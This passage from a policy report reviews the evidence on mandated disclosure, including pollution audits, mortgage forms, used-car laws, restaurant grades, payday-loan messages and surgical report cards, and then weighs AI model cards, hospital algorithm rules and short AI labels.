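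Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit, but the true figure was 59 percent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

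Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the results don't show how much each one contributed. But they are strong evidence that auditors' incentives, rather than a lack of skill, had caused most of the false reports.

Rechecking some audits could help even if developers continued to pay their auditors. Suppose an auditor expects to lose $50,000 in future fees by reporting a violation. If the state rechecks one audit in ten and always detects a false report, the penalty must exceed $500,000 to make honesty the better choice. If it rechecks half of them, a penalty just above $100,000 is enough. The risk of losing other clients' trust, and therefore their business, may also deter false reports.

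AI audits often lack uniform criteria, so two auditors may disagree about which tests matter and what counts as passing. In a pollution audit, a second technician can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit. Guha and colleagues identify the lack of uniform criteria as an obstacle to AI audits, along with cost and the difficulty of keeping auditors independent. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, even a well-paid auditor with full access would first have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

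## What mandated disclosure has done in other markets

Even an accurate disclosure helps only if it changes what someone does. Governments have required sellers to disclose facts for more than a century, so researchers have had many chances to study the effects. Much of the evidence is discouraging, and the best-known success is now in doubt. But some disclosures have changed behavior, and lawmakers could have foreseen the causes of many of the failures.

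### The argument that disclosure fails

The leading critics of mandated disclosure are the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred statutes that require disclosure from businesses, including pawnshops, art dealers and dog breeders. They then reviewed the research on whether such rules help people make decisions, and concluded that the rules usually fail because lawmakers, sellers and readers must all do difficult jobs well for them to succeed.

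Lawmakers tend to require too much disclosure. They hear about the family that lost its house or the patient who died, but rarely from the people who pay for an unnecessary rule. Disclosure is also an easy response because it costs the government little and doesn't restrict prices or products. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 to pass the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state interest rates and fees in a standard form.

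Each disclosure rule may look reasonable by itself, but the forms add up. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that Americans receive at least 50 forms when they close on a mortgage. A federal agency had carefully tested and improved one of these forms, but no agency has the authority to reduce the number of forms. They compare people's attention to a common pasture that each lawmaker uses without considering the others.

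Sellers can obey a rule without informing anyone. The privacy notice at the University of Michigan's hospital was six large pages of print so small that Schneider could not read it even with his glasses on. Professionals who don't want to hide anything may not do much better. In a study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9 percent of decisions met the researchers' standard for a complete discussion, which included the alternatives, risks and uncertainties.

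Readers then have to understand the information and use it, and many don't want to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe researchers who mailed patients an explanation of how their health insurers paid doctors, then telephoned to quiz them and repeat what they had missed. Patients learned a lot, but most still answered half or fewer of the questions correctly.

### How much people read and understand

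Hardly anyone reads software licenses. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In an earlier version of the study, cited by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the typical reader spent 29 seconds on an agreement, though the agreements averaged more than 2,000 words. One software company offered $1,000 in its license agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

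This is strong evidence that people don't open long documents, but weaker evidence about mandated disclosure. Companies write most license terms to protect themselves, and a shopper buying a cheap program loses little by ignoring them. The study cannot show what would happen if a law put one important number next to the "buy" button.

Mortgages are a fairer test, because the forms exist to inform borrowers and a mistake can cost thousands of dollars. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) examined how well 819 recent borrowers in 12 locations understood the forms that federal law then required. Both economists worked for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Nearly nine in ten borrowers could not identify the loan's total upfront charges, according to *How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (Salmon, 2007). Two-thirds did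 not realize that they would pay a substantial penalty for refinancing within two years. Lacko and Pappalardo (2010) later reported that nearly a quarter of those who saw the existing forms could not identify even the settlement charges, a narrower item.

Lacko and Pappalardo also designed a new form and randomly assigned borrowers to the old forms or the new one. Borrowers with the new form were significantly better at recognizing the costs. Bad forms therefore caused some of the failure, and lawmakers can fix them.

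Improved disclosure forms may help borrowers less in a lender's office than in a laboratory. In *Ineffective in Any Form*, Choplin and LeBoeuf tracked people's eye movements in three experiments as they read home-loan disclosures. After hearing a statement such as "Your loan is at 4%", people looked for the 4 percent and stopped without checking whether the rate could change later. Improved forms reduced this habit, but much of the benefit was at risk once the experimenter started a distracting conversation. Since real borrowers usually read the forms while a salesperson talks to them, Choplin and LeBoeuf think many need a mortgage counselor.

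### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking participants to estimate the value of a jar of coins. Participants saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each got a suggestion from an adviser who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

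| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the estimators they advised knew about the conflict. They may have expected the estimators to discount their advice, or felt entitled to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough, so on average disclosure made their estimates less accurate and increased the advisers' pay.

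This was a laboratory game for small stakes, and an adviser with a reputation to protect might behave differently. But the disclosure revealed only the direction of the bias, not its size, so estimators had to guess how much to subtract. Disclosures outside the laboratory often have the same defect. A general warning that an AI system "can make mistakes" leaves its users with the same problem.

### Wisconsin's used-car law

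The closest real test of the label in the lemons example comes from used cars, the market Akerlof described. In the 1970s, Wisconsin required used-car dealers to tell buyers in writing about significant defects that the dealers could find with reasonable diligence. If hidden defects were driving good cars off the market, this rule should have brought some of those cars back.

An early study seemed to find a large benefit. McNeil, Nevin and colleagues (1978), in *Market Discrimination Against the Poor and the Impact of Consumer Disclosure Laws*, surveyed people who had bought used cars in Wisconsin before and after the law took effect, as well as buyers in Iowa and Minnesota. They compared the price each buyer paid with the car's Blue Book value, a standard guide price. After adjusting for the car's age and purchase price, they found that Wisconsin buyers had paid about 12 percent more before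 the law than after it.

Disclosure may not have saved buyers this much, for several reasons. Without the adjustments, the difference was less than 5 percent and could easily have been due to chance. Adjusting for the purchase price is questionable because that price is also part of the result McNeil and colleagues were trying to explain. Wisconsin had also begun to require dealers to repair certain safety items, which could have affected prices. About three-quarters of the sample did not respond, although a telephone check suggested that their experiences were similar to those of respondents.

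Buyers were also no more likely to know about a defect before purchase after the law took effect. McNeil and colleagues suggest that dealers may have repaired some cars to avoid reporting their defects. This would have helped buyers without giving them any information, but the survey could not establish whether it happened.

Buyers with incomes below $6,000 paid about 10 percent more for the same value than those with incomes above $24,000, and the law did not change this gap. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite only this result and omit the apparent overall fall in prices.

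Later research was less favorable to the law. In *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market*, Lacko (1986) used a telephone survey of 1,743 people who had recently bought or sold a used car to compare cars bought from dealers in Wisconsin with cars bought from dealers elsewhere. He found no effect on quality or price.

Lacko's other results help explain why. He compared cars bought from strangers through newspaper advertisements with cars bought from friends and relatives. Strangers have more reason to conceal a defect, so if sellers knew about defects that buyers could not see, the advertised cars should have been worse.

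| | Bought through an advertisement | Bought from a friend or relative |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's rating of mechanical condition, out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Share with repairs since purchase | 62% | 37% |
| Average spending on repairs | $265 | $80 |

These figures are for cars between eight and fifteen years old, and they fit the lemons argument well, but there was no significant difference among newer cars. The prices of newer cars also did not reflect their mechanical condition, which suggests that buyers could not judge it. Lacko concluded that sellers of newer used cars seemed as uncertain as the buyers. A duty to disclose known defects does little to remedy this symmetric ignorance.

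The clearest evidence of a lemons problem among older cars came from private sales, but Wisconsin's law applied only to dealers. Dealers, who have a reputation to protect, appeared to sell better old cars than strangers who advertised. The law may still have helped with dealers' older cars, but the survey included only 13 of these from Wisconsin, too few to tell.

Buyers also received the required information late. Lacko reports that most dealers seem to have handed over the form as the buyer signed the contract, although Wisconsin later required a sticker on the car. The EU AI Act's instructions for use could also arrive too late for buyers to compare products, but the public database should prevent this for most listed uses.

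In *Used Vehicles, Lemons Markets, and Used Car Rules*, Hoffer and Pratt (1987) compared repair spending on recently bought used pickup trucks in three states. Spending was no lower in Wisconsin, which required disclosure, than in Iowa, which required a safety inspection, or Minnesota, which required neither. They also describe how a disclosure law could make a lemons market worse. If certifying a vehicle costs a dealer more than buyers will pay to avoid the risk of a bad one, the dealer will offer less for used vehicles, and some owners of good ones will decide not to sell.

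In 1981, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a national rule that would have required used-car dealers to disclose certain major defects they knew about. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule; Sale of Used Motor Vehicles* (1984) recounts that both houses of Congress voted to veto the rule in 1982, the Supreme Court ruled a year later that Congress had no such power, and the agency reopened the question after car dealers sued. The final rule dropped the known-defects requirement and instead required dealers to post a window sticker with the warranty terms, a list of problems that can occur in any car, and a suggestion to ask about an independent inspection.

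Wisconsin kept its own rule. According to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Vehicle buyer's guide*, dealers must now inspect and test-drive each car and disclose any defects they notice, but they don't have to take it apart. A dealer therefore can't avoid disclosure by not inspecting the car, though a defect deep in the engine may go undiscovered.

### Restaurant grades and payday loans

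The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows became the standard example of successful disclosure. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with other parts of California before and after the county introduced the grades. They found that hygiene scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

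Restaurant grading had less success in San Diego and New York. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of a later book by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, summarizes Daniel Ho's 2012 study of both cities. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grade was easy to read but gave diners almost no information. In New York, a restaurant's score in one year had little correlation with its scores at later inspections, which suggests that inspectors did not measure hygiene consistently. Ho found no health benefit in either city.

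Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) then called the Los Angeles result itself into question. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, they repeated the analysis with more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards even without them. Using the same method, they also found an "effect" in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

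This removes the main evidence that the grades prevented illness, but it does not prove that they had no effect. Diners may also value a clean kitchen even if a dirty one would not have made them ill. But the hospital figures were why many people regarded disclosure as a proven way to improve safety.

Payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers are supposed to repay from their next paycheck, provide better experimental evidence. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2011) reports an experiment in which a national chain of lenders printed different messages on the envelopes holding borrowers' cash. One message showed how the fees add up in dollars. At $15 for every $100, someone who borrows $300 and renews the loan every two weeks pays $45 in fees after two weeks, $90 after a month and $270 after three months. Borrowing the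 same amount on a credit card at 20 percent interest would cost about $15 over three months.

In one experiment, a message that showed payday borrowers the cost of their loans in dollars reduced their borrowing by roughly a tenth over the next four months. A message comparing annual percentage rates, the figure that lending laws usually emphasize, had a weaker effect. The dollar amounts probably worked better because they matched the borrower's decision about whether to renew the loan once more. Still, most borrowers carried on as before, and the experiment needed a lender willing to tell customers how expensive its loans were.

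Disclosure can change choices without teaching people much. Bubb describes a study in which customers at Starbucks bought 6 percent fewer calories per transaction after the chain posted calorie counts. The counts may have worked mainly as a reminder. Surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of them, but more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their purchases.

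Graphic warnings on cigarette packs go further in this direction. A study that Bubb cites estimated that they reduced the share of Canadians who smoke by 12 to 20 percent. But pictures of diseased lungs do not necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate. In survey data that Bubb analyzed, only 41.5 percent of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking. The other 58.5 percent already overestimated the risk or judged it correctly, so a picture that makes the danger feel greater makes their beliefs less accurate.

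Bubb therefore regards such warnings as attempts to change behavior, which need a different justification from attempts to inform. They make sense when the government has good reason to think that most people should choose differently, but then a ban or a product standard may work better. In the United States they also face constitutional limits like those at issue in xAI's lawsuit. A federal appeals court struck down a set of graphic cigarette warnings in 2012.

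### When sellers improve the number instead of the product

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart surgery that showed how many patients died under each hospital's or surgeon's care. The states wanted to steer patients toward the best surgeons and encourage the others to improve. But surgeons can also lower their reported death rates by refusing the patients most likely to die.

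Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Ninety are at low risk, and 1 percent of them die after surgery. The other ten are very ill, and 15 percent of them die with surgery but 25 percent die without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.4 patients die on average, and the published death rate is 2.4 percent. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest, the published rate falls to 1 percent, but 3.4 of the 100 patients die on average. Adjusting the figures for how ill patients are reduces the incentive to refuse the sickest, as long as the official formula includes everything the surgeon can see.

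*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found evidence that this happened by comparing elderly heart-attack patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere. The study included patients who never had surgery, because those whom surgeons turned away would not appear in surgical death rates. After the report cards came out, surgery shifted toward healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The study covered only the first few years, so it could not rule out that hospitals would eventually improve.

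Sellers may also neglect whatever the required disclosures leave out. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study which found that nursing homes shifted their efforts toward the kinds of care covered by their published ratings and away from other kinds. The study found no evidence that overall quality had improved. An AI developer required to publish its score on one medical test could respond by training its model for that test.

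The American sesame-labeling rule, which took effect in January 2023, led some companies to add a little sesame flour to their bread and declare it, the Associated Press reported in December 2022. They found this cheaper than the cleaning needed to keep traces of sesame out of other products made in the same bakery, and they couldn't simply list sesame as an ingredient when a product contained none. The labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer foods they could eat.

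A mandate can also displace information that sellers used to volunteer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that American food advertisements made fewer nutritional comparisons after the 1990 labeling law, and focused on narrower matters such as total fat. A study of the new labels alone will miss these losses, though they don't cancel the benefit Mathios found in the salad dressing market.

### Replies to the critics

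Ben-Shahar and Schneider favor a general presumption against mandated disclosure. They compare it to bloodletting, which doctors were right to abandon even before they had a better treatment. Eric Orts, a legal scholar, argues in *Defending Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review) that they reached this conclusion by leaving out successes such as company accounts, fuel economy labels, the Energy Star label for efficient appliances and greenhouse gas reporting.

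Orts shows that the critics' selection of examples is incomplete, but he gives little evidence that his own examples work. Energy Star is voluntary, so it is weak evidence about mandates. His comparison with driver's licenses and tax returns is even weaker, because those give the government information it can act on directly. The critics are mainly concerned with information for people making a choice. A confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services may be closer to a tax return than to a nutrition label, but only if officials have the power to respond to it.

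He is more persuasive about private contracts. Companies' lawyers, not disclosure laws, produce much of the small print that annoys people, such as the iTunes terms. The software license study therefore supports the claim that people don't read small print, but it adds little evidence about disclosure mandates.

Orts also points out that disclosure can change how the disclosing companies behave. Having to collect and publish a figure can prompt managers to examine their own performance, or embarrass them into improving it. For example, some of the chemical companies mentioned earlier cut their pollution before the public had reacted. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider whether report cards had a similar effect on hospitals, since some studies reported better care after them. But they point out that it is hard to tell from those studies whether surgery got better or the patients were healthier,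 the problem that Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tried to solve.

The critics also judge disclosure by a high standard. As Bubb explains, they ask whether it equips people to understand a complex choice and make a well-considered decision. They accept that some disclosures improve understanding, but count these as failures if people still know too little to decide well. The payday-loan envelope would probably fail this test because it did not turn borrowers into careful financial planners, even though it led some of them to stop paying very high fees.

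Bubb agrees that long disclosures usually fail, and expects that careful cost-benefit analysis would lead governments to repeal many of them. He objects to a general presumption against mandated disclosure because it discourages people from asking why one rule worked better than another. When San Diego gives every restaurant an A, that failure alone does not show whether the government should reform the inspections, replace the grades with fines or closures, or drop the policy.

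Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that reformers have been simplifying disclosures for decades with little success. A single score leaves out much of what matters in a complicated choice, and lawmakers soon add more requirements anyway. They have more hope for intermediaries, which they say do not need mandates. That is true of a magazine that can buy a toaster and test it, but less so when the important facts are in a company's own records, as they often are with AI.

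### A checklist for disclosure rules

*Full Disclosure* (2007), a book by Fung, Graham and Weil, offers a more hopeful account based on 18 disclosure policies. They examined the effectiveness of eight in detail and judged six at least moderately effective. Bubb doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure policies work, and notes that the book seldom compares disclosure with other kinds of regulation. The book's main contribution is its explanation of why results differ so much.

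Fung, Graham and Weil start from the fact that people have limited time and energy. Readers act on new information only if they value it, can easily understand it and receive it in a form that fits the way they already make choices. The same limits apply to sellers, whose response completes the action cycle described earlier. Combined with the failures in Wisconsin, San Diego, New York and elsewhere, this suggests a checklist for a proposed rule:

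- **Knowledge:** The seller already has the fact, or the law makes someone find it out.
- **Coverage:** The rule applies to the sellers who are hiding the problem.
- **Measurement:** Different inspectors or testers would get similar results, and the results differ between good and bad products.
- **Value:** The fact matters to the people who will receive it.
- **Timing:** They receive it before they commit themselves, at the point where they compare their options.
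- **Clarity:** They can understand it quickly, even with a salesperson talking to them.
- **Choice:** They can do something about it, such as buying another product.
- **Response:** Sellers can tell that people are reacting, and can afford to improve.
- **Gaming:** Improving the product is easier than improving the number or avoiding difficult customers.

A rule that fails one of these tests is likely to disappoint unless an intermediary or a regulator can make up for the weakness. Passing all of them does not guarantee success. The Los Angeles restaurant grades pass most of them about as well as any policy could, but the best current evidence does not show that the grades reduced hospitalizations.

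## Who reads AI disclosures and what they do with them

Doctors, purchasing managers, programmers, insurers and journalists might all read a disclosure about an AI system, and each would use it differently. Researchers know much less about these readers than about people who read mortgage forms. The best evidence comes from an online experiment and a short-lived American rule for hospital software.

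### An experiment with labeled AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that simulated a lemons market with 330 participants. Each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

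Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and lemons (bad systems) only 15 percent. Each group's pool contained three, six or nine lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Under partial disclosure, participants also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. Full disclosure added a data-quality score, which let participants identify the good systems with certainty. Only 30 people had full disclosure, and all of them had nine lemons in their pool.

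Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good:

P(good | high score) = (1 − *λ*)*γ* / [(1 − *λ*)*γ* + *λβ*]

Here *λ* is the share of lemons, *γ* is the chance that a good system has a high score (1 in this experiment) and *β* is the chance that a lemon has one (1/3). With six lemons, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3), or two-thirds. Counting gives the same result, since four good systems and two lemons have high scores.

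A system picked from those six is right 65 percent of the time, while one picked blindly from all ten is right 45 percent of the time. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. So when six of the ten systems are lemons, people do better by delegating than by deciding themselves only if they use the score to choose a system.

| Lemons among ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked blindly | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Accuracy of a high-scoring system | Extra coins per ten decisions with scores |
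|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 88% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 67% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 25% | 34% | 8 (no clear gain) |

Showing people the accuracy score did not change how often they used AI, but it helped them avoid lemons, or bad systems. A gain of 36 coins is a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. When nine of the systems were lemons, a system with a high score had only a one-in-four chance of being good, so most people should have stopped delegating. In the two groups that faced nine lemons without full disclosure, participants still delegated about a third of their decisions.

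People without scores learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. Participants with full disclosure could always see which system would be right nine times out of ten, yet they delegated only 58 percent of their decisions. Using that system every time would have earned them an expected 810 coins over the whole experiment, but on average they earned 147 fewer. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust may explain this, but they did not test these explanations.

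The experiment is good evidence that people can use a simple, truthful score even when it is incomplete. But it had no real sellers, so nobody could choose which tests to report or improve a system after losing customers, and prices never changed. The lemons were also unusually bad, since a system that is right 15 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question does much worse than a coin toss. Quality meant only accuracy and good data, and none of the simulated systems had a hidden goal that a label could reveal or miss.

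### The rule for hospital software

American hospitals are a place to test AI disclosures on real readers. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a tool that warns of sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, explains that these facts include who paid for the tool, which patients it suits, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs.

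The US health department proposed scrapping this disclosure duty in December 2025. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" using any of the 31 items. It also had none that the duty had led a hospital to drop a deficient algorithm or test one on its own patients. The department had once predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone. Software companies told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the information.

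This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The duty was less than a year old, and many hospitals may not have bought a new tool in that time. Hospitals and software companies also had little reason to publish records of who had opened a model card.

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the proposal, citing an inquiry into hospital algorithms it started in 2022. Many hospitals had told the department that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased, and that they had little insight into how vendors built their models. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But respondents may value transparency without using the information disclosed, and neither the inquiry nor the survey measured whether the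 cards had changed a hospital's decision.

The federal health department finalized the rule in October 2026, and the disclosure duty ends on December 28. The department expects the whole rule, which also removes 14 unrelated certification requirements, to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

Supporters and opponents of the change had different readers in mind. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read model cards at the bedside, but reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the main readers were the hospital's procurement, safety and governance teams. A committee that reads a card once and rejects a bad tool protects every patient on whom the hospital would have used it, so how often doctors open the card during a shift is a poor measure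 of its value.

Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### Whether system cards change what people choose

There is little direct evidence on whether system cards affect purchases. *Learning From the Best* (2026) instead studied Hugging Face, where developers can choose among many free models, to see which features of a model's page are associated with popularity. It found that the most important documentation features help a practitioner understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. Twelve of the 18 popular cards it sampled also discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But this does not show that such warnings affect anyone's choice, because developers of popular models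 may have more time to write good cards.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using similar models as a control group. This isolates the effect of a card better than comparing popular models with unpopular ones, but it cannot separate the effect of a card's warnings from that of its instructions, which make the model easier to use.

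*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) reports that many readers of model cards are developers who want to know whether a model will help their own product comply with laws and standards. The paper compares 26 sets of ethical guidelines with ten model cards and other research on documentation. The cards focused on capability and reliability and tended to neglect matters such as fairness and users' autonomy.

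Even the performance figures in a model card may not help a downstream provider much. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance independent users measured. A firm that reads the card still has to test the model on its own task, though the card can help it decide what to test.

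Companies that buy finished AI products often have more practical concerns. In a survey described in a Fortune commentary (2026), corporate buyers wanted, among other things, tools that connected to their existing personnel and customer systems, rather than smarter models or more features. The commentary gives sales advice to startup founders and does not show that buyers ignore system cards. But a buyer who chooses a product because it fits the company's software may have few alternatives left by the time anyone reads about its risks.

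### Letting someone else do the reading

If 1,000 companies were considering the same model and each spent ten hours reading its 200-page system card, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. An independent tester could spend 100 hours reading the card and checking its claims, then publish a one-page verdict that all of them could use. But the tester would be hard to fund, because companies can read a public verdict without paying for it. If developers paid instead, the tester would have the conflict of interest described earlier for auditors.

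Experts can also notice problems that ordinary buyers would miss. The California Department of Justice describes a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used patients' healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. If a label had truthfully stated that the tool predicted costs, an expert could have recognized the problem, but a busy hospital manager might have missed it.

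Campaigners and journalists can find information that no company or agency volunteers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records about WISeR, a Medicare pilot program in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, Medicare officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors, without a public announcement, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

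In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human reviewers raised that to 84 percent by approving more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Patients would want to know this because the vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied treatment. The campaigners obtained the figures because public records law covered the program. They could not use that law to get the confidential incident reports under SB 53.

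Insurers can influence buyers more directly, by charging more for risky choices. Tomei and colleagues cite American commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to make improvements such as new roofs. Cybersecurity insurers can charge less to customers with good defenses and refuse those with poor ones. AI is harder to insure because many products depend on the same few models, so one defect could produce claims across several industries at once. Courts have also not settled who is liable for many kinds of AI failure.

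Investors also have money at stake and staff who read long documents. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, propose requiring AI disclosures through American securities law, which already makes listed companies report facts that matter to investors. Under their proposal, the Securities and Exchange Commission would define which AI incidents companies must report, such as systemic model failures and major outages. Large private companies that raise money from hundreds of shareholders would also have to report publicly. Auditors, banks, journalists and courts could then use the same reports.

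This proposal has the advantage of using existing institutions, but it would require companies to disclose only facts that matter to investors. A company would have to disclose a model failure that drove customers away, but might not have to disclose one that hurt people who never found out and so never sued or complained. Insurers can also overlook this kind of harm, because they lose money only on harm for which a policyholder can claim.

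### Short labels and long reports

If buyers will not read a long report, a law could require a short label instead. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault proposes one on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. The label would give a model's release date, the cutoff date of its training data, the languages it supports, the location of the developer's headquarters, links to its terms of service and possibly its scores on standard benchmarks. Only companies that develop base models would have to publish it, not those that adapt someone else's.

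Perault argues that long disclosures do little for users and put startups at a disadvantage, because large companies already employ lawyers and policy staff. A $500,000 compliance cost is 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $5 million a year, but 0.05 percent for one that earns $1 billion. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this argument, since lighter rules would help the startups it owns shares in. The argument is also weaker against SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

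Most of the facts on the proposed label are already easy to find. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish two of them, the release date and the supported languages. Only the benchmark scores concern how well the model works, and an average score would hide the problem in the earlier hiring example, where a model misread CVs with foreign degrees far more often than other CVs. Perault would also let developers vary the format somewhat, which could make labels harder to compare.

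A short label can contain more useful facts if it covers one product with a known purpose. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, designed a label called Model Facts (unrelated to Perault's proposal) for Sepsis Watch, a model used with hospital patients. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* updates the label to cover the 31 items in the federal hospital rule. The update illustrates the critics' warning that short disclosures tend to grow.

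| | Perault's AI Model Facts | Duke's Model Facts | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A general model | One clinical tool | A general model |
| Content | Dates, languages, location, terms, benchmark scores | Intended patients, risks, training data, testing | Detailed tests, risks and safeguards |
| Most likely reader | Someone choosing a chatbot | A hospital committee | A tester, researcher or regulator |
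| What the reader may still miss | Rare failures and harm to others | How the tool will perform at a particular hospital | The important facts, if the reader has little time |

Erlei and colleagues favor brief disclosures placed where people make their choice, in a standard format that sellers cannot easily manipulate. Their experiment only partly supports this advice because it did not compare a short label with a long report. Full disclosure meant showing two scores instead of one, and people did much better with two. This suggests that a label should include whichever facts separate good systems from bad, even if that makes it slightly longer.

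Labels and long reports can also work together. Most buyers cannot use a full report, but a hospital could use the label to reject unsuitable tools. An independent tester could use the report to check the label and look for problems it leaves out.

### When the harm falls on someone else

Better information does not help much if the buyer has no reason to care about it. The University of California, San Francisco, reported bias in an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. According to the California Department of Justice, the algorithm double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often than others. If both patients arrive, one has to wait, but double-booking helps the clinic fill its schedule, so a clinic that knew about the bias could still save money by using the tool.

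Tomei and colleagues use a formula for the value of an AI investment that makes this problem easy to see:

Risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

*E*(*X*) is the buyer's expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how much that return could vary, and *λ* (unrelated to the share of lemons above) measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. They point out that the expected return is private and excludes harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it.

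Suppose a company can choose between two equally risky AI systems. System A has an expected return of $100,000, and system B has an expected return of $90,000. A also causes an average of $50,000 in harm to people outside the company, while B causes none. B is clearly better when everyone is counted, but a company that cares only about its own return will choose A, even if an accurate label discloses the harm.

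Disclosure would help if A's failures hurt the company itself. If the label showed that A's return varied by $40,000 instead of $10,000, the company would value A at only $80,000 and switch to B. A label can therefore make buyers more careful about risks to themselves without making them more careful about risks to others.

Some buyers may prefer a more dangerous system. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack can also make it refuse harmless requests, so an honest customer may find a less protected model more convenient. A criminal could use a label that disclosed weak safeguards to choose which model to use.

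Each customer also has little influence over the risk of a catastrophe. A company that switches to a safer model pays the whole cost of switching, but it reduces the risk only slightly and shares that benefit with everyone else. The developer may not pay for all the damage, because the damage could exceed the value of everything it owns, and insurance covers losses only up to the policy's limit. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, could cover some larger losses. They do not claim that markets alone can adequately protect society.
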